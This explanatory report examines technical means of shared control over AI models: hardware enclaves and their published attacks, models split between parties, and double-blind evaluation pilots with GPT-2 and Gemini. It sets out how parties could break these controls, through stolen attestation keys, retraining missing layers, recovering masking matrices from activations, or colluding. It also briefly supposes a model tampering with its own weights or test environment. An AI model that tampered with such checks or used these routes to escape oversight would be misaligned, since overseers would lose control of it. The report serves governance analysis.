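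Designs for parties that distrust one another also have this dependence. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that lets several parties ask a language model questions about one another's confidential data. The parties don't trust the server or one another, but they all trust the chip manufacturer and anything signed with its key. A company and its national regulator might accept that, but governments that share a model might not, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies and a foreign government could fear that the US government would compel them to help it.

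Security also depends on which protected mode is used. NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal, introduced in October 2026, gives an AI developer a dedicated server and keeps the infrastructure's owner out. The developer's own administrators and host software remain trusted, according to NVIDIA's documentation. This suits a company that rents servers and wants protection from their owner, but it would not suit a regulator that wants a veto over the developer, because the veto has to bind the developer's staff too. The regulator would need a mode such as a confidential virtual machine, which also isolates the model from the host's administrators.

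Even perfect hardware would not extend protection beyond the enclave. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that the technology protects the environment in which a program runs, not the program itself. A flaw in the serving software could still expose the weights or let one party skip an approval. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* also excludes attacks on availability, as well as networks and storage outside the enclave.

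### Published attacks and the manufacturers' replies

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published attacks that broke the guarantees of several enclave families, including Intel's and AMD's. The best-known attacks of 2025 required physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence against such attacks, attributes two of them to a shared weakness in how current processors encrypt memory and concludes that a real fix requires new hardware. Owners of existing servers therefore cannot expect an update to remove the weakness completely.

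Some attacks don't require physical access to the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

AMD does not promise protection against physical tampering. *AMD SEV-SNP* argues that the recent attacks confirm this position, because AMD's published guarantee never ruled them out. AMD has still responded to some of them. Its firmware now checks for one class of attack when a machine starts and includes the result in the attestation report, and AMD's security advisories track other classes.

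AMD's position is consistent, but it does little to help anyone who relies on remote attestation, because signatures made with a stolen signing key look exactly like genuine ones. Help Net Security describes this as a sharp limit of OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, and OPAQUE refers users to the attack research without claiming to have solved the problem. A key service that accepted such a signature could release the model to an unprotected machine, and the other parties would permanently lose their veto.

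### When a governing party owns the building

*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. This is a reasonable defence for ordinary cloud customers, because the cloud company checks who enters and would risk its whole business by tampering with customers' machines. The likely attacker is an intruder or a dishonest employee with little time and a high chance of being caught.

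Under shared governance, however, the party that guards the hardware may also have a reason to attack it. Suppose a company, a regulator and a foreign research institute control a model together, and an enclave in the institute's data centre runs it only with approval from all three. The institute employs the guards. If it wanted to use the model without the others, its staff could switch off the cameras, work on the machine for months and practise on identical hardware bought elsewhere, and they would need to extract the key only once. The regulator and the company might never find out, since a stolen key leaves no trace in the attestation reports.

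Dividing the decryption key among the three parties would not prevent this. The enclave has to reassemble the key to run the model, and the complete weights are then inside a machine that one party owns. The parties' approvals control what the enclave does, but they can't stop someone who gets past its hardware protections.

Physical custody matters most when the building's owner does not already have the model, either because the parties trained it inside enclaves or because the developer placed it on another party's premises. A developer that kept the original weights does not need to attack an enclave to get them.

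One remedy is to put the machines in a building that belongs to none of the parties and let all of them inspect it. They would then need to know that the machine they are connected to is in that building, which ordinary attestation does not establish. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses this by tying a confidential machine to a particular data centre. Such proof helps if everyone trusts the data centre's owner, but if the owner is the party the others want to restrain, it only confirms that the machine is where that party could tamper with it.

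The parties could also place different layers of the model in enclaves in different buildings. Someone who broke into one enclave would then get only some of the weights, but the connections between the layers would be slower.

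## Experiments that split a model between parties

Parties can also divide a model's layers between their own computers without using enclaves, so nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer. In 2018 Martic and colleagues used small models to measure how hard it is for a party to replace the layers it doesn't hold. Pluralis, a research lab that wants models to be "owned by the collective", has since trained much larger split models with volunteers over the internet.

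### One training step in numbers

Suppose a model has only two weights and multiplies its input by both. Alice holds the first weight, 0.5, and Bob holds the second, 3. For an input of 4, the correct answer is 6.

1. Alice multiplies 4 by 0.5 and sends the activation, 2, to Bob.
2. Bob multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 6. This is 2 too low, so the error is −2.
3. Bob multiplies the error by his weight and sends the result, −6, to Alice as the gradient.
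4. Bob multiplies the error by the activation to get the gradient for his own weight, −4. He moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction, here 0.005 times the gradient, which raises it to 3.02.
5. Alice multiplies −6 by her input of 4 to get −24. With the same step size, her weight rises to 0.62.

The model now gives 4 × 0.62 × 3.02 = 7.49, so the error has shrunk from 2 to about 0.5.

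Bob can learn something about Alice's weights from the messages. If he knows that the input was 4, he can divide the activation by 4 to recover her original weight. A real layer has too many weights to recover with a single division, but every known input gives Bob more information about them.

### The cost of replacing a missing layer

Martic and colleagues called the attacker's task model completion. The attacker has the training data and every layer except the missing one, fills the gap with random weights and retrains the model until it performs as well as before. The measure of security is the cost of this retraining divided by the cost of the original training:

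hardness(α) = inf over T′ of E[ C′(ℓ) / C(ℓ) ]

Here ℓ is a level of performance, C(ℓ) is the number of steps the original training took to reach it, and C′(ℓ) is the number of steps that a retraining method T′ takes. E is the average over random runs, and "inf" means that only the method needing the fewest steps counts. The result lies between 0, when the attacker can replace the missing layer without any training, and 1, when replacing it takes as many steps as the original training.

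α is the fraction of the original improvement that the attacker wants to recover. Suppose training reduces a model's error rate from 100% to 40%. At α = 1 the attacker has to get the error rate back down to 40%, and at α = 0.8 to 52%. If the original training took 50,000 steps to reach 52% and the retraining takes 5,000, the hardness at that level is 0.1.

Martic and colleagues tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also tested three agents that learn by trial and error. A3C and Rainbow played Atari games, and IMPALA played 28 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of simulated 3D environments. In each experiment they reset one layer or block of layers and retrained the model. They used 10 random seeds for A3C, five for IMPALA and three for the others.

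They tried up to four retraining methods. The most successful was usually to keep training the whole model, including the layers the attacker already had. Another method froze those layers and trained only the missing one. For A3C, they also tried larger replacement layers and different random starting weights, but neither helped.

The table gives the average hardness for the better of the two main methods. Each range covers the different layers that they reset.

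| Model | Full recovery | 80% of the way |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.39 to 0.59 | 0.08 to 0.23 |
| ResNet50 | 0.34 to 0.37 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| A3C | 0.11 to 0.68 | 0.05 to 0.60 |
| Rainbow, without the old agent's experience | 0.70 to 0.71 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Rainbow, with it | 0.38 to 0.51 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| IMPALA | 0.39 to 0.52 | Not reported |

In many settings, full recovery took about 40% as much training as the original. An attacker who would accept a somewhat worse image classifier could get one with much less training. With ResNet50, 80% recovery never took more than about 8% of the steps that the original training had needed to reach the same level.

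The game-playing agents were generally harder to restore because they generate their own training data. An agent with a missing layer plays badly, so it has to rediscover useful moves before it can learn from them. Rainbow keeps a record of its last million moves, and an attacker with that record could restore the agent much more easily. Parties that split such an agent would therefore have to guard its records as well as its layers.

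### Which layers give the strongest veto

The number of missing weights made little difference to how hard they were to replace. Martic and colleagues found no significant difference in hardness between a large AlexNet with 55 million weights and a small one with 7 million. In A3C, replacing the first layer, which has 8,192 weights (less than 1% of the total), took 68% of the original training. Replacing a later layer with 1.2 million weights took only 34%.

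A party that wants a strong veto should therefore care more about which layers it holds than about how many weights they contain. A3C's early layers were the hardest to replace, possibly because all later layers depend on their output. The pattern was much weaker in AlexNet and Rainbow, so it may not hold for other kinds of model.

It also matters whether the parties divide the model between layers or within them. Martic and colleagues expected that a split within layers, which gives each party some of the weights in every layer, would be easy to undo. Dropout, a common training technique, randomly switches off parts of each layer, so the model learns to work without them.

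The results for ResNet50 are discouraging for modern language models because both use connections that skip past each layer, so each layer adds to the signal instead of replacing it. Martic and colleagues suggest that this spreads information across the network, which would make any single layer easier to replace.

### Why the figures are upper bounds

These figures are all upper bounds, because an attacker needs only one fast method and Martic and colleagues tried just a few. They thought much faster methods probably exist.

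The AlexNet results show how much the method can matter, because the training timetable probably determined how long retraining took. Training usually starts with large adjustments to the weights and moves to smaller ones on a fixed timetable. The first reduction came after 60,000 batches of images in the original training and after 30,000 in the retraining. Getting 90% of the way took half as long in the retraining as in the original training, whichever layer was missing and with no reported variation between runs. A faster timetable might have lowered that fraction.

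Even if the 40% figure is accurate, it would deter some parties more than others. An attacker would have to spend $40 million to steal a model that cost $100 million to train. This would stop most thieves, but a government or a large company might consider it a reasonable price for permanently escaping a partner's veto.

The experiments also left out one of the attacker's main advantages. Bob receives Alice's activations at every step and could record them. He could then train a replacement layer to reproduce those activations, which would give him far more information per example than training it from the final answers alone. Martic and colleagues mentioned this possibility but did not test it. Alice's layer changes throughout training, so the most useful recordings would come from the end of training or from the finished model.

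A model's answers can also reveal some of its weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 attack that stole a language model's projection layer using a limited number of ordinary queries. A party whose only share was that layer would have a weak veto.

### Making old and new pieces incompatible

Long and colleagues at Pluralis address a different weakness. When many strangers train a model together, one of them can collect every piece of the model by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under a new name. The Pluralis method keeps changing the pieces so that those collected at different times don't fit together.

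It relies on pairs of matrices that cancel each other out. A matrix is a grid of numbers that converts one list of numbers into another, and an invertible matrix has an inverse that undoes the conversion. Suppose Alice's last layer produces the activation (3, 1). Bob multiplies these two numbers by his weights, 2 and 5, and adds the products to get 11.

Now Alice picks a random invertible matrix T and sends it to Bob:

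T = [1 1; 0 1], with inverse [1 −1; 0 1]

The semicolon separates the rows. Alice multiplies her layer's weights by T, so the layer now produces (3, 4) for the same input. Bob multiplies his weights by the inverse, which turns 2 and 5 into −3 and 5. The result is still 11. Both then delete T. They later repeat the process with a second matrix, [1 0; 2 1].

| Alice's layer | Bob's layer | Alice sends | Bob's weights | Result |
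|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | (3, 1) | 2 and 5 | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| After the first change | After the first change | (3, 4) | −3 and 5 | −9 + 20 = 11 |
| After the second change | After the second change | (11, 4) | −3 and 11 | −33 + 44 = 11 |
| After the first change | After the second change | (3, 4) | −3 and 11 | −9 + 44 = 35 |

The last row shows what happens to someone who copied Alice's layer after the first change and Bob's after the second. To make the layers fit, they would need the second matrix, which no longer exists. If several changes had taken place between the two copies, they would need the product of all those matrices.

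The real method mostly uses orthogonal matrices, which keep rounding errors small because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Language models also need some adjustments because they rescale activations between layers, which would otherwise stop the matrices from cancelling.

### Overhead and attacks

Long and colleagues tested the method on two finished models, Qwen 2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2-1B, with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. At standard 32-bit precision, the models predicted text as well after 10,000 changes to their weights as before. At the lower precision common in practice, rounding errors eventually made the models unusable. Applying the changes to a more precise copy of the weights, kept on disk, solved the problem.

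Making a change every 30 seconds slowed Llama 3.2-1B by about 3% and increased its memory use by 10%. The researchers also trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, and got almost the same results with and without the changes, though training with them took 1.6% longer. They used Muon, a training algorithm that works with these matrices, and other algorithms might not work unmodified.

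To test the security, the researchers joined layers of Llama 3.2-1B taken from different times. The combined model predicted text about as badly as one with random weights. Training it to a fixed level of performance took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach that level from scratch.

This figure also depends on the attack. The researchers retrained the combined model's weights, but an attacker who understood the method could keep the weights fixed and search only for the missing matrices. For a model as wide as Llama 3.2-1B, each matrix has about 4 million numbers, compared with about a billion weights in the whole model.

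An attacker can recover the missing matrix more directly from activations. The activations for the same input before and after a change differ only by that matrix, so an attacker who sees enough such pairs can calculate it exactly. For Llama 3.2-1B, the attacker would need 2,048 independent pairs, and a single text of 1,024 tokens could provide up to half of them.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that this attack would cost almost nothing compared with training, but they consider it impractical because the protocol can prevent identical inputs. Preventing them may be harder under shared governance, because the parties are likely to use the model too, and any of them could submit the same prompt twice for innocent reasons.

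### How many participants can collude

The method assumes that most participants are honest and that any attacker controls only a tiny fraction of the computers. If the protocol reassigns computers at random at every time step, the chance that an attacker gets a compatible set of pieces is roughly:

(*T* − 2) × (3*pR*)^*S*

Here *T* is the number of time steps, *p* is the attacker's share of the computers, *R* is the number of copies of each piece and *S* is the number of pieces. The 3 is there because pieces from three consecutive steps can still be made to fit.

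If a model is split into ten pieces with ten copies of each, an attacker who runs 0.1% of the computers would almost certainly see every piece within 1,000 steps without the changing matrices. With them, the attacker's chance of getting a compatible set is less than one in a trillion. But the exact version of the formula gives an attacker with 2% of the computers a 98% chance within 10,000 steps, which take about three and a half days at one change every 30 seconds.

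A protocol can lower this risk by always giving each computer the same piece, as Long and colleagues recommend. Shared governance would normally work that way, because a company, a regulator and a research institute would agree in advance who holds what. They would also know one another, so they would not need to stop strangers from rejoining under false names. The changing matrices could still protect them against a thief who copied one party's layers in March and another's in June.

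They would not protect against collusion between the parties. If all but one of the parties pooled their layers at the same moment, those layers would fit together, and the colluders would only have to retrain the missing ones. In a group of three, two parties could do this.

Long and colleagues also warn that the method could make a model harder to govern. If nobody can assemble the weights, outsiders cannot inspect them or shut the model down by seizing them, which could help people who want to run a harmful service. All the experiments were simulations on single machines, so none involved independent parties with a reason to cheat.

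### Pluralis's public training runs

Pluralis has tested the splitting itself on a larger scale. Its *What is Agora?* lists three public runs in which volunteers trained a language model together, each holding one part of it. The table's computation figures for the first and third runs are estimates based on the rule of six operations per weight per token. The figure for the second is Pluralis's own measurement.

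| Run | Date | Weights | Training text | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion tokens | About 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 531.8 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion tokens | About 4.9 × 10²¹ |

The third run had the largest model but used much less computation than the second, because its purpose was to test new software.

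*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B in detail. It gives the size of the training text as 500 billion tokens, slightly less than the figure in Pluralis's list. The run lasted 40 days and used 330 contributor nodes, mostly machines with consumer graphics cards on internet connections. The model was split into seven stages of several consecutive layers each, and every node held one stage.

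The main technical obstacle was the amount of data sent between stages. One text of 4,096 tokens produced 671 megabits of activations at each boundary, which would take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Pluralis designed the layers so that their output always stayed within a much smaller set of possible values, which let the nodes send about a hundredth of the data and rebuild the activations without loss.

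The run processed about 170,000 tokens a second, 63% of the speed of a conventional data centre with the same computing power. The model learned almost as well as one with the same design that Pluralis trained on a dedicated cluster. Splitting a model between distant parties is therefore practical for training at this size, with far less overhead than MPC or HE.

Splitting a model between parties can also work for inference. According to Long and colleagues, Petals, an earlier system that spreads models across many people's computers, reached 6 tokens a second with a model of 70 billion weights. Park and colleagues' encrypted model was a tenth of that size and took 33 seconds per token.

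### Who could have stopped Pluralis-8B

Pluralis had the full weights, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever does. It ran the first and last stages alone, had four nodes in each of the five middle stages, and saved copies of the weights every 500 steps. The claim was true of the outside contributors, who could join only the middle stages.

Pluralis didn't need the contributors' consent to train the model. It completed the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps on its own machines before letting anyone else join. Pluralis' public dashboard showed in an early reading that Pluralis supplied 92% of the computing power and contributors 8%. The contributors' share later grew, but the first and last stages alone still provided 30% of the total.

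No contributor could veto anything either, because about 15 nodes held copies of each middle stage, and the software sent work to another copy whenever one failed. Contributors joined 669 times and dropped out 607 times during the run. When a large group left at once around step 40,000, the model's error rose briefly, then came back down within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening.

Avraham and colleagues count this as a success because volunteers' computers are unreliable and training has to continue without them. It would be a failure for shared governance, because the more parties hold the same layers, the more of them have to refuse before the model stops. Each party would have a veto only if it held at least one layer that nobody else had. A power cut at any party would then also stop the model, unless each party kept spare copies of its own layers.

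Pluralis, by contrast, could have stopped the run by switching off the first or last stage, or by refusing to let new contributors in. It could also exclude any contributor by declining to renew the short-lived digital credentials it issued, which all contributors needed. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised and required specific Pluralis nodes.

These runs apparently did not use the changing matrices. Avraham and colleagues describe them as an extension of the system and leave them out of the run's configuration, and Pluralis does not list them among the research behind its system. Pluralis' *Overview* also says that protection against participants who want to disrupt training is "not yet implemented".

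A contributor who kept rejoining might therefore have collected all five middle stages. They would still have lacked the first and last, which together contained 12 of the model's 32 main layers.

Pluralis has published its software, but neither its technical report on Pluralis-8B nor its list of past runs records a release of the weights. Either way, contributors do not control how the model is used. If Pluralis released the weights, anyone can run the model, and if it kept them private, it can run the model without the contributors' consent. Pluralis' *A Third Path* proposes that contributors earn money from the models they train. This would give them a reason to take part, but not a veto over how anyone uses the model.

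### Runs in which everyone has a full copy

Most other groups that train models over the internet use data parallelism, which, like federated learning, gives each participant a complete copy of the model. Participants exchange data less often than they would with a split model, so slow connections matter less.

This approach has produced larger models. Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers presented it in early 2026 as the largest run of this kind. By the same rule of six operations, its training used about 15 times as much computation as that of Pluralis-8B.

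Covenant-72B is more impressive as engineering but weaker as evidence for shared governance, because someone who disagrees with the group can leave with a working model, and the group can continue without them.

### Keeping back a small part

A developer can also give away most of a model and keep a small part that the rest needs to work. OML, short for "open, monetizable and loyal", is one such proposal. Users run most of the model on their own machines but need the owner's part for every answer, so the owner can charge for each use or refuse it.

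This gives the owner a veto and protects the model against copying. Users can stop using their own copies but have no say over anyone else's, and the owner still has the complete model. To share control, the owner would have to give other parties their own essential pieces of the model and delete its copies of those pieces.

Withholding a small part of the model could be effective if it is the right part, as the first layer of A3C suggests. But users would see the missing part's inputs and outputs every time they ran the model. They could use them to train a substitute, as Bob could with Alice's activations.

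### The distance to frontier models

The split models are far smaller than frontier models. Pluralis-13B has less than a seventieth as many weights as a trillion-weight model. The hypothetical frontier model used earlier to estimate training in enclaves would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about 390 times as many as Pluralis-8B. Training it at the same speed as Pluralis-8B would take 43 years.

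Pluralis-8B ran on about 100 graphics processors at a time. As an example of conventional training, Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which used 16,384 H100s. A few companies or governments that split a model between their own data centres could use far more hardware and much faster connections than Pluralis's volunteers.

Larger models should also be easier to split in one respect, because the parties would spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. According to Avraham and colleagues, doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the calculations within them. The argument is theoretical, though runs of models with up to 13 billion weights support it so far.

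The security of a split is harder to predict for a model as large as a frontier model. Martic and colleagues' largest network had 55 million weights, and Long and colleagues tested their attack on a model with about 1 billion. Retraining a missing layer of a frontier model might take a much larger or smaller share of the original training than it did in either experiment.

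## Pilots in which a developer and an outside body shared control of a test

Testing a model poses a small version of the problem that shared governance addresses when the developer and the outside evaluator don't fully trust each other. The developer won't hand over its weights, and the evaluator doesn't want to reveal its questions, because a model trained on them would score too high. A double-blind evaluation uses a secure enclave to hide each side's secrets from the other. In pilots of this method in 2024 and 2026, either side could also stop the test by withholding its approval. No outside contributor to Pluralis's training runs had that power.

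### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined ran the first pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as the first practical test, to their knowledge, of NVIDIA's H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations. Both organisations used public material instead of secret material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in place of its own models, and the institute used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, in place of a confidential test.

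Each organisation set up a server with PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software that lets outsiders work with data they cannot see. A third copy of PySyft ran in an enclave in Microsoft's Azure cloud, on an AMD processor and an H100. The organisations also published mock versions of their assets, with the right format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write and debug the test without access to the real ones.

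The researcher then submitted the code, along with rules on what it could use, how it would run and who would receive the output. Once Anthropic and the institute had each reviewed and signed the code, the researcher could start the job. The two servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. The researcher received the result, and the enclave deleted what was left and shut down.

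Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The team had also wanted to measure how long each organisation needed to get internal permission to take part, but it reported no figure.

### The claim of shared governance

In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) concluded that the exercise had shown a government body and an AI company can negotiate and enforce "shared governance over evaluations of frontier models". They acknowledged that the model and the questions were public and that applying the method to the largest models would take much more engineering, but they considered the basic research problems solved.

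This conclusion is partly right. Two organisations agreed on a computation, and the enclave could certify that it had run only the code both had signed. But GPT-2 was five years old and tiny by the standards of 2024. Neither organisation's veto could have stopped the other from running the test, since the institute could have downloaded GPT-2 and asked it the five questions on a laptop, and Anthropic could have downloaded the questions.

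The trial also did not show whether a developer would trust an enclave with valuable weights. OpenMined later acknowledged that the trial had given useful feedback but had missed the central milestone, in which two organisations use enclaves to protect assets that really are confidential.

### The 2026 evaluation of Gemini

Google DeepMind announced a pilot of double-blind AI evaluations on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google keeps secret, in two separate evaluations.

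The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded in January 2026, ran one of these pilots with prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. They came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. The suppliers who wrote them had signed non-disclosure agreements, and few members of MLCommons' own working groups had seen the prompts.

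Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other evaluation. It used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

Evaluators usually send their prompts through the developer's ordinary interface, where the developer could read them, and rely on contracts and promises that the developer won't keep a record. Trask and colleagues cite research that, by their reading, found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 models. An evaluator could avoid this risk by running the model on its own computers, but Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outsider readable frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

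They set out the procedure as follows:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and its own code.
2. One of them launches an enclave and pays for it. In the pilots, the enclave was on Google Cloud and had an Intel processor and a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and compares it with the fingerprint it expects.
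4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version for the other to work with.
5. Both upload their real assets and code in encrypted form. They can black out passages of code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each reviews the other's code and sends its approval to the enclave.
7. Once the enclave has both approvals, it runs the code and releases the result to whichever side, or sides, they chose beforehand.

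In its evaluation, AVERI encrypted the prompts, and it alone decrypted and graded the answers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a small amount of quantitative data. Nobody published a safety score for the model, so the pilots provide evidence about the method but no public evidence about how Gemini handles dangerous requests.

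| | 2024 trial | AVERI's 2026 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, secret weights |
| Questions | Five public rows | Unused prompts from a private reserve |
| Hardware | AMD processor and H100, on Azure | Intel processor and H100, on Google Cloud |
| Code review | Both sides could read the code | Some of Google's code stayed hidden |
| Who vouched for the enclave | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google, using NVIDIA's tools for the GPU |
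| Published timings | 28 minutes in all | None |

The 2024 trial, which had nothing at stake, was stricter in two ways than the later one. Once Google had something to protect, it showed the other party less of the code and did some of the checking that outside companies had done in 2024.

### Approving code with hidden passages

An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the company that owns the machine, but a double-blind evaluation has to protect two users of the same machine from each other. This is simple if both users can read the whole program. For example, two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer could agree on a few lines of code that compare their bank balances, print the answer and delete everything.

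Google and AVERI could not do this as easily, because the code that runs Gemini contains trade secrets and an evaluator's grading code may contain them too. Each side would have to approve a program it could only partly read.

Trask and colleagues propose limiting the hidden code to an agreed list of operations. Code for a neural network consists largely of small standard operations, such as adding two grids of numbers. Anyone can look these up in open-source libraries, and they cannot send data over a network. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the blacked-out passages use only operations on the list.

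Suppose Google blacks out 40 lines of code. AVERI can see that they contain only additions, multiplications and similar steps, but not the order of those steps. A line that sent AVERI's prompts to another Google server would need a networking function, which is not on the list of allowed functions, so the check would fail. If the check passes, AVERI can approve the 40 lines without knowing what they calculate.

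The list for the evaluator's hidden code has to be stricter, because the evaluator receives the output and a program that does only arithmetic could copy some of the weights into it. Trask and colleagues therefore want that list to exclude operations that could leak the developer's intellectual property, as well as those that reach the network.

The pilots did not fully apply this safeguard. Gemini uses some proprietary operations that don't exist in open-source libraries, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. Some of the code was therefore neither inspected nor covered by the list. Google told AVERI, and AVERI accepted this. The job still could not run without AVERI's approval, but AVERI had to approve some of the code on trust.

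### Google's part in checking Google

The security argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to betray a user. In these pilots, Google was both the cloud company and the developer. It supplied the machine through Google Cloud, wrote the code that nobody outside the company could fully inspect, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore depended on Google for much of the evidence that Google was keeping to the agreement.

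One remedy is a reproducible build, in which outsiders compile the public source code themselves and check that the result has the same fingerprint as the software in the enclave. Trask and colleagues want this for every layer of software above the chip's firmware, because otherwise outsiders can use the fingerprint only to confirm that the software is some fixed version, and can't tell what that version does.

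The source code for the operating system in Google's enclave is open, Google publishes the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce it. An evaluator can confirm that the enclave is running the version Google published, but cannot rebuild that version to confirm what is in it.

Trask and colleagues describe the off-switch as the host's only special privilege. In a test, the host could use it to make the other side lose a run, but not to run the job alone.

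The estimate of less than 5% computing overhead comes from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements of the H100, not from the pilots. Wang and colleagues measured much larger overhead on the same type of chip, but the difference hardly matters for a single evaluation.

People who took part wrote most of the published accounts. Half of the technical report's thirty authors list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined. OpenMined thanks Google for early funding. OpenMined's software is open source, so outsiders can at least examine the part of the system that collects the approvals.

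### One approved job among many copies

The pilots created joint control of a proprietary model for one inference job. The parties were separate organisations with something to lose, and the enclave would not run the job until both had agreed. AVERI also had some financial independence. MINT Research reports that it took no payment for the work and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, although it accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

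The shared control covered only the copy of the model inside the enclave. Google had offered the same model to the public since July 2025 (Kilpatrick and Gleicher, 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available*). If AVERI had refused its approval, it would have prevented only its own test, and Google could have kept running its other copies without asking AVERI or Singapore.

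The two vetoes also gave the parties unequal power. A developer that refuses a test leaves the evaluator without one, while an evaluator that refuses to run its own test puts little pressure on the developer and may even suit it. Beers and Toner noticed this imbalance in OpenMined's earlier projects, in which the model's owner could reject any research question, and suggested laws that would oblige companies to accept important research.

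According to MINT Research, Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits from 2028. Such a requirement makes it harder for developers to avoid scrutiny, but it gives auditors no say in when a model runs.

Proposals for outside access to training would also let developers release models without outsiders' consent. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, wants third parties to examine unfinished versions of a model, its training data and the developer's response to warning signs. Outsiders would learn much more than they do now. According to MINT Research, Apollo expects the cost to be modest because the review would run alongside training and never block a release.

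Test questions can also stay secret without joint control if one trusted body runs the tests. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST opened a programme in which developers submit models for testing on hidden data. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a closed environment in which NIST supplies the infrastructure, metrics and scoring.

Google's description of the model as "frontier class" is generous. Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, and a newer version existed by March 2026. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) presents the newer version's test results. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also fitted entirely on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. If all its weights were held in that memory at one byte each, it had at most 80 billion weights.

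The pilots were also not the start of a permanent arrangement. Brundage, who founded AVERI, writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute wants to make frontier audits possible and is not trying to be the auditor itself.

### Review by people and the move to larger models

The participants say that computing is no longer the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues say the bottleneck is legal agreements and code review, both of which need a lot of coordination between people. The 2024 timings are consistent with this, since people accounted for 96% of the 28 minutes. But a five-row test of a tiny model was bound to compute quickly, so that percentage is a poor guide to a large evaluation. The 2026 report gives no timings, so the claim rests on the participants' judgement. Their judgement is plausible, because Google's security, legal and engineering staff all had to deal with unfamiliar software.

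Both teams hope to make the process almost automatic, with something like the lock icon in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without showing users the certificates behind it. This would clearly improve secrecy.

Shared governance is a harder case because the parties use the review to decide whether to consent. A regulator could use a lock icon to confirm that the agreed software is intact, but not to judge whether a particular use is a good idea. As a compromise, the parties could approve a program once and let it run on new inputs until somebody changes it, but a developer that updates its software every week would then need a new approval each time.

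Larger models bring technical problems too. The next milestone for Trask and colleagues is a cluster of many servers with H100s or B200s, linked by encrypted connections. The cluster would have to cope with slow traffic between protected servers. The 2024 team also warned of a new kind of leak, in which the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details of a model even if nobody can read the messages.

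They also plan to hide the model's architecture from evaluators. In 2024, the institute could see all of GPT-2's internal design, but a developer with a secret design would want evaluators to write their tests without learning it.

More speculatively, attestation could help in tests of models with advanced hacking skills. Trask and colleagues suggest that if a model tampered with its own weights or test environment, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would halt. But the system they describe takes each fingerprint as the software loads, so something would have to keep measuring to detect a later change.

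### Linking a test result to the model in use

The procedure in the Gemini pilots has no step for proving that the weights under test are the ones customers use. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that does. It works in three stages:

1. An enclave can compress the model so that it fits on smaller hardware. It publishes a signed statement that links the fingerprints of the two versions.
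2. The developer sends the encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and enters the result in a public log, together with the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions.
3. When the developer offers the model to users, another enclave loads it only if its fingerprint matches the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that ties it to the test result.

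A developer that quietly replaced the model after the audit could no longer produce a valid statement, so the test still has an effect when the model is in everyday use. But the auditor gains no veto, because it has nothing left to withhold once the result is in the log, and the developer can still run the model on ordinary servers for customers who don't ask for proof.

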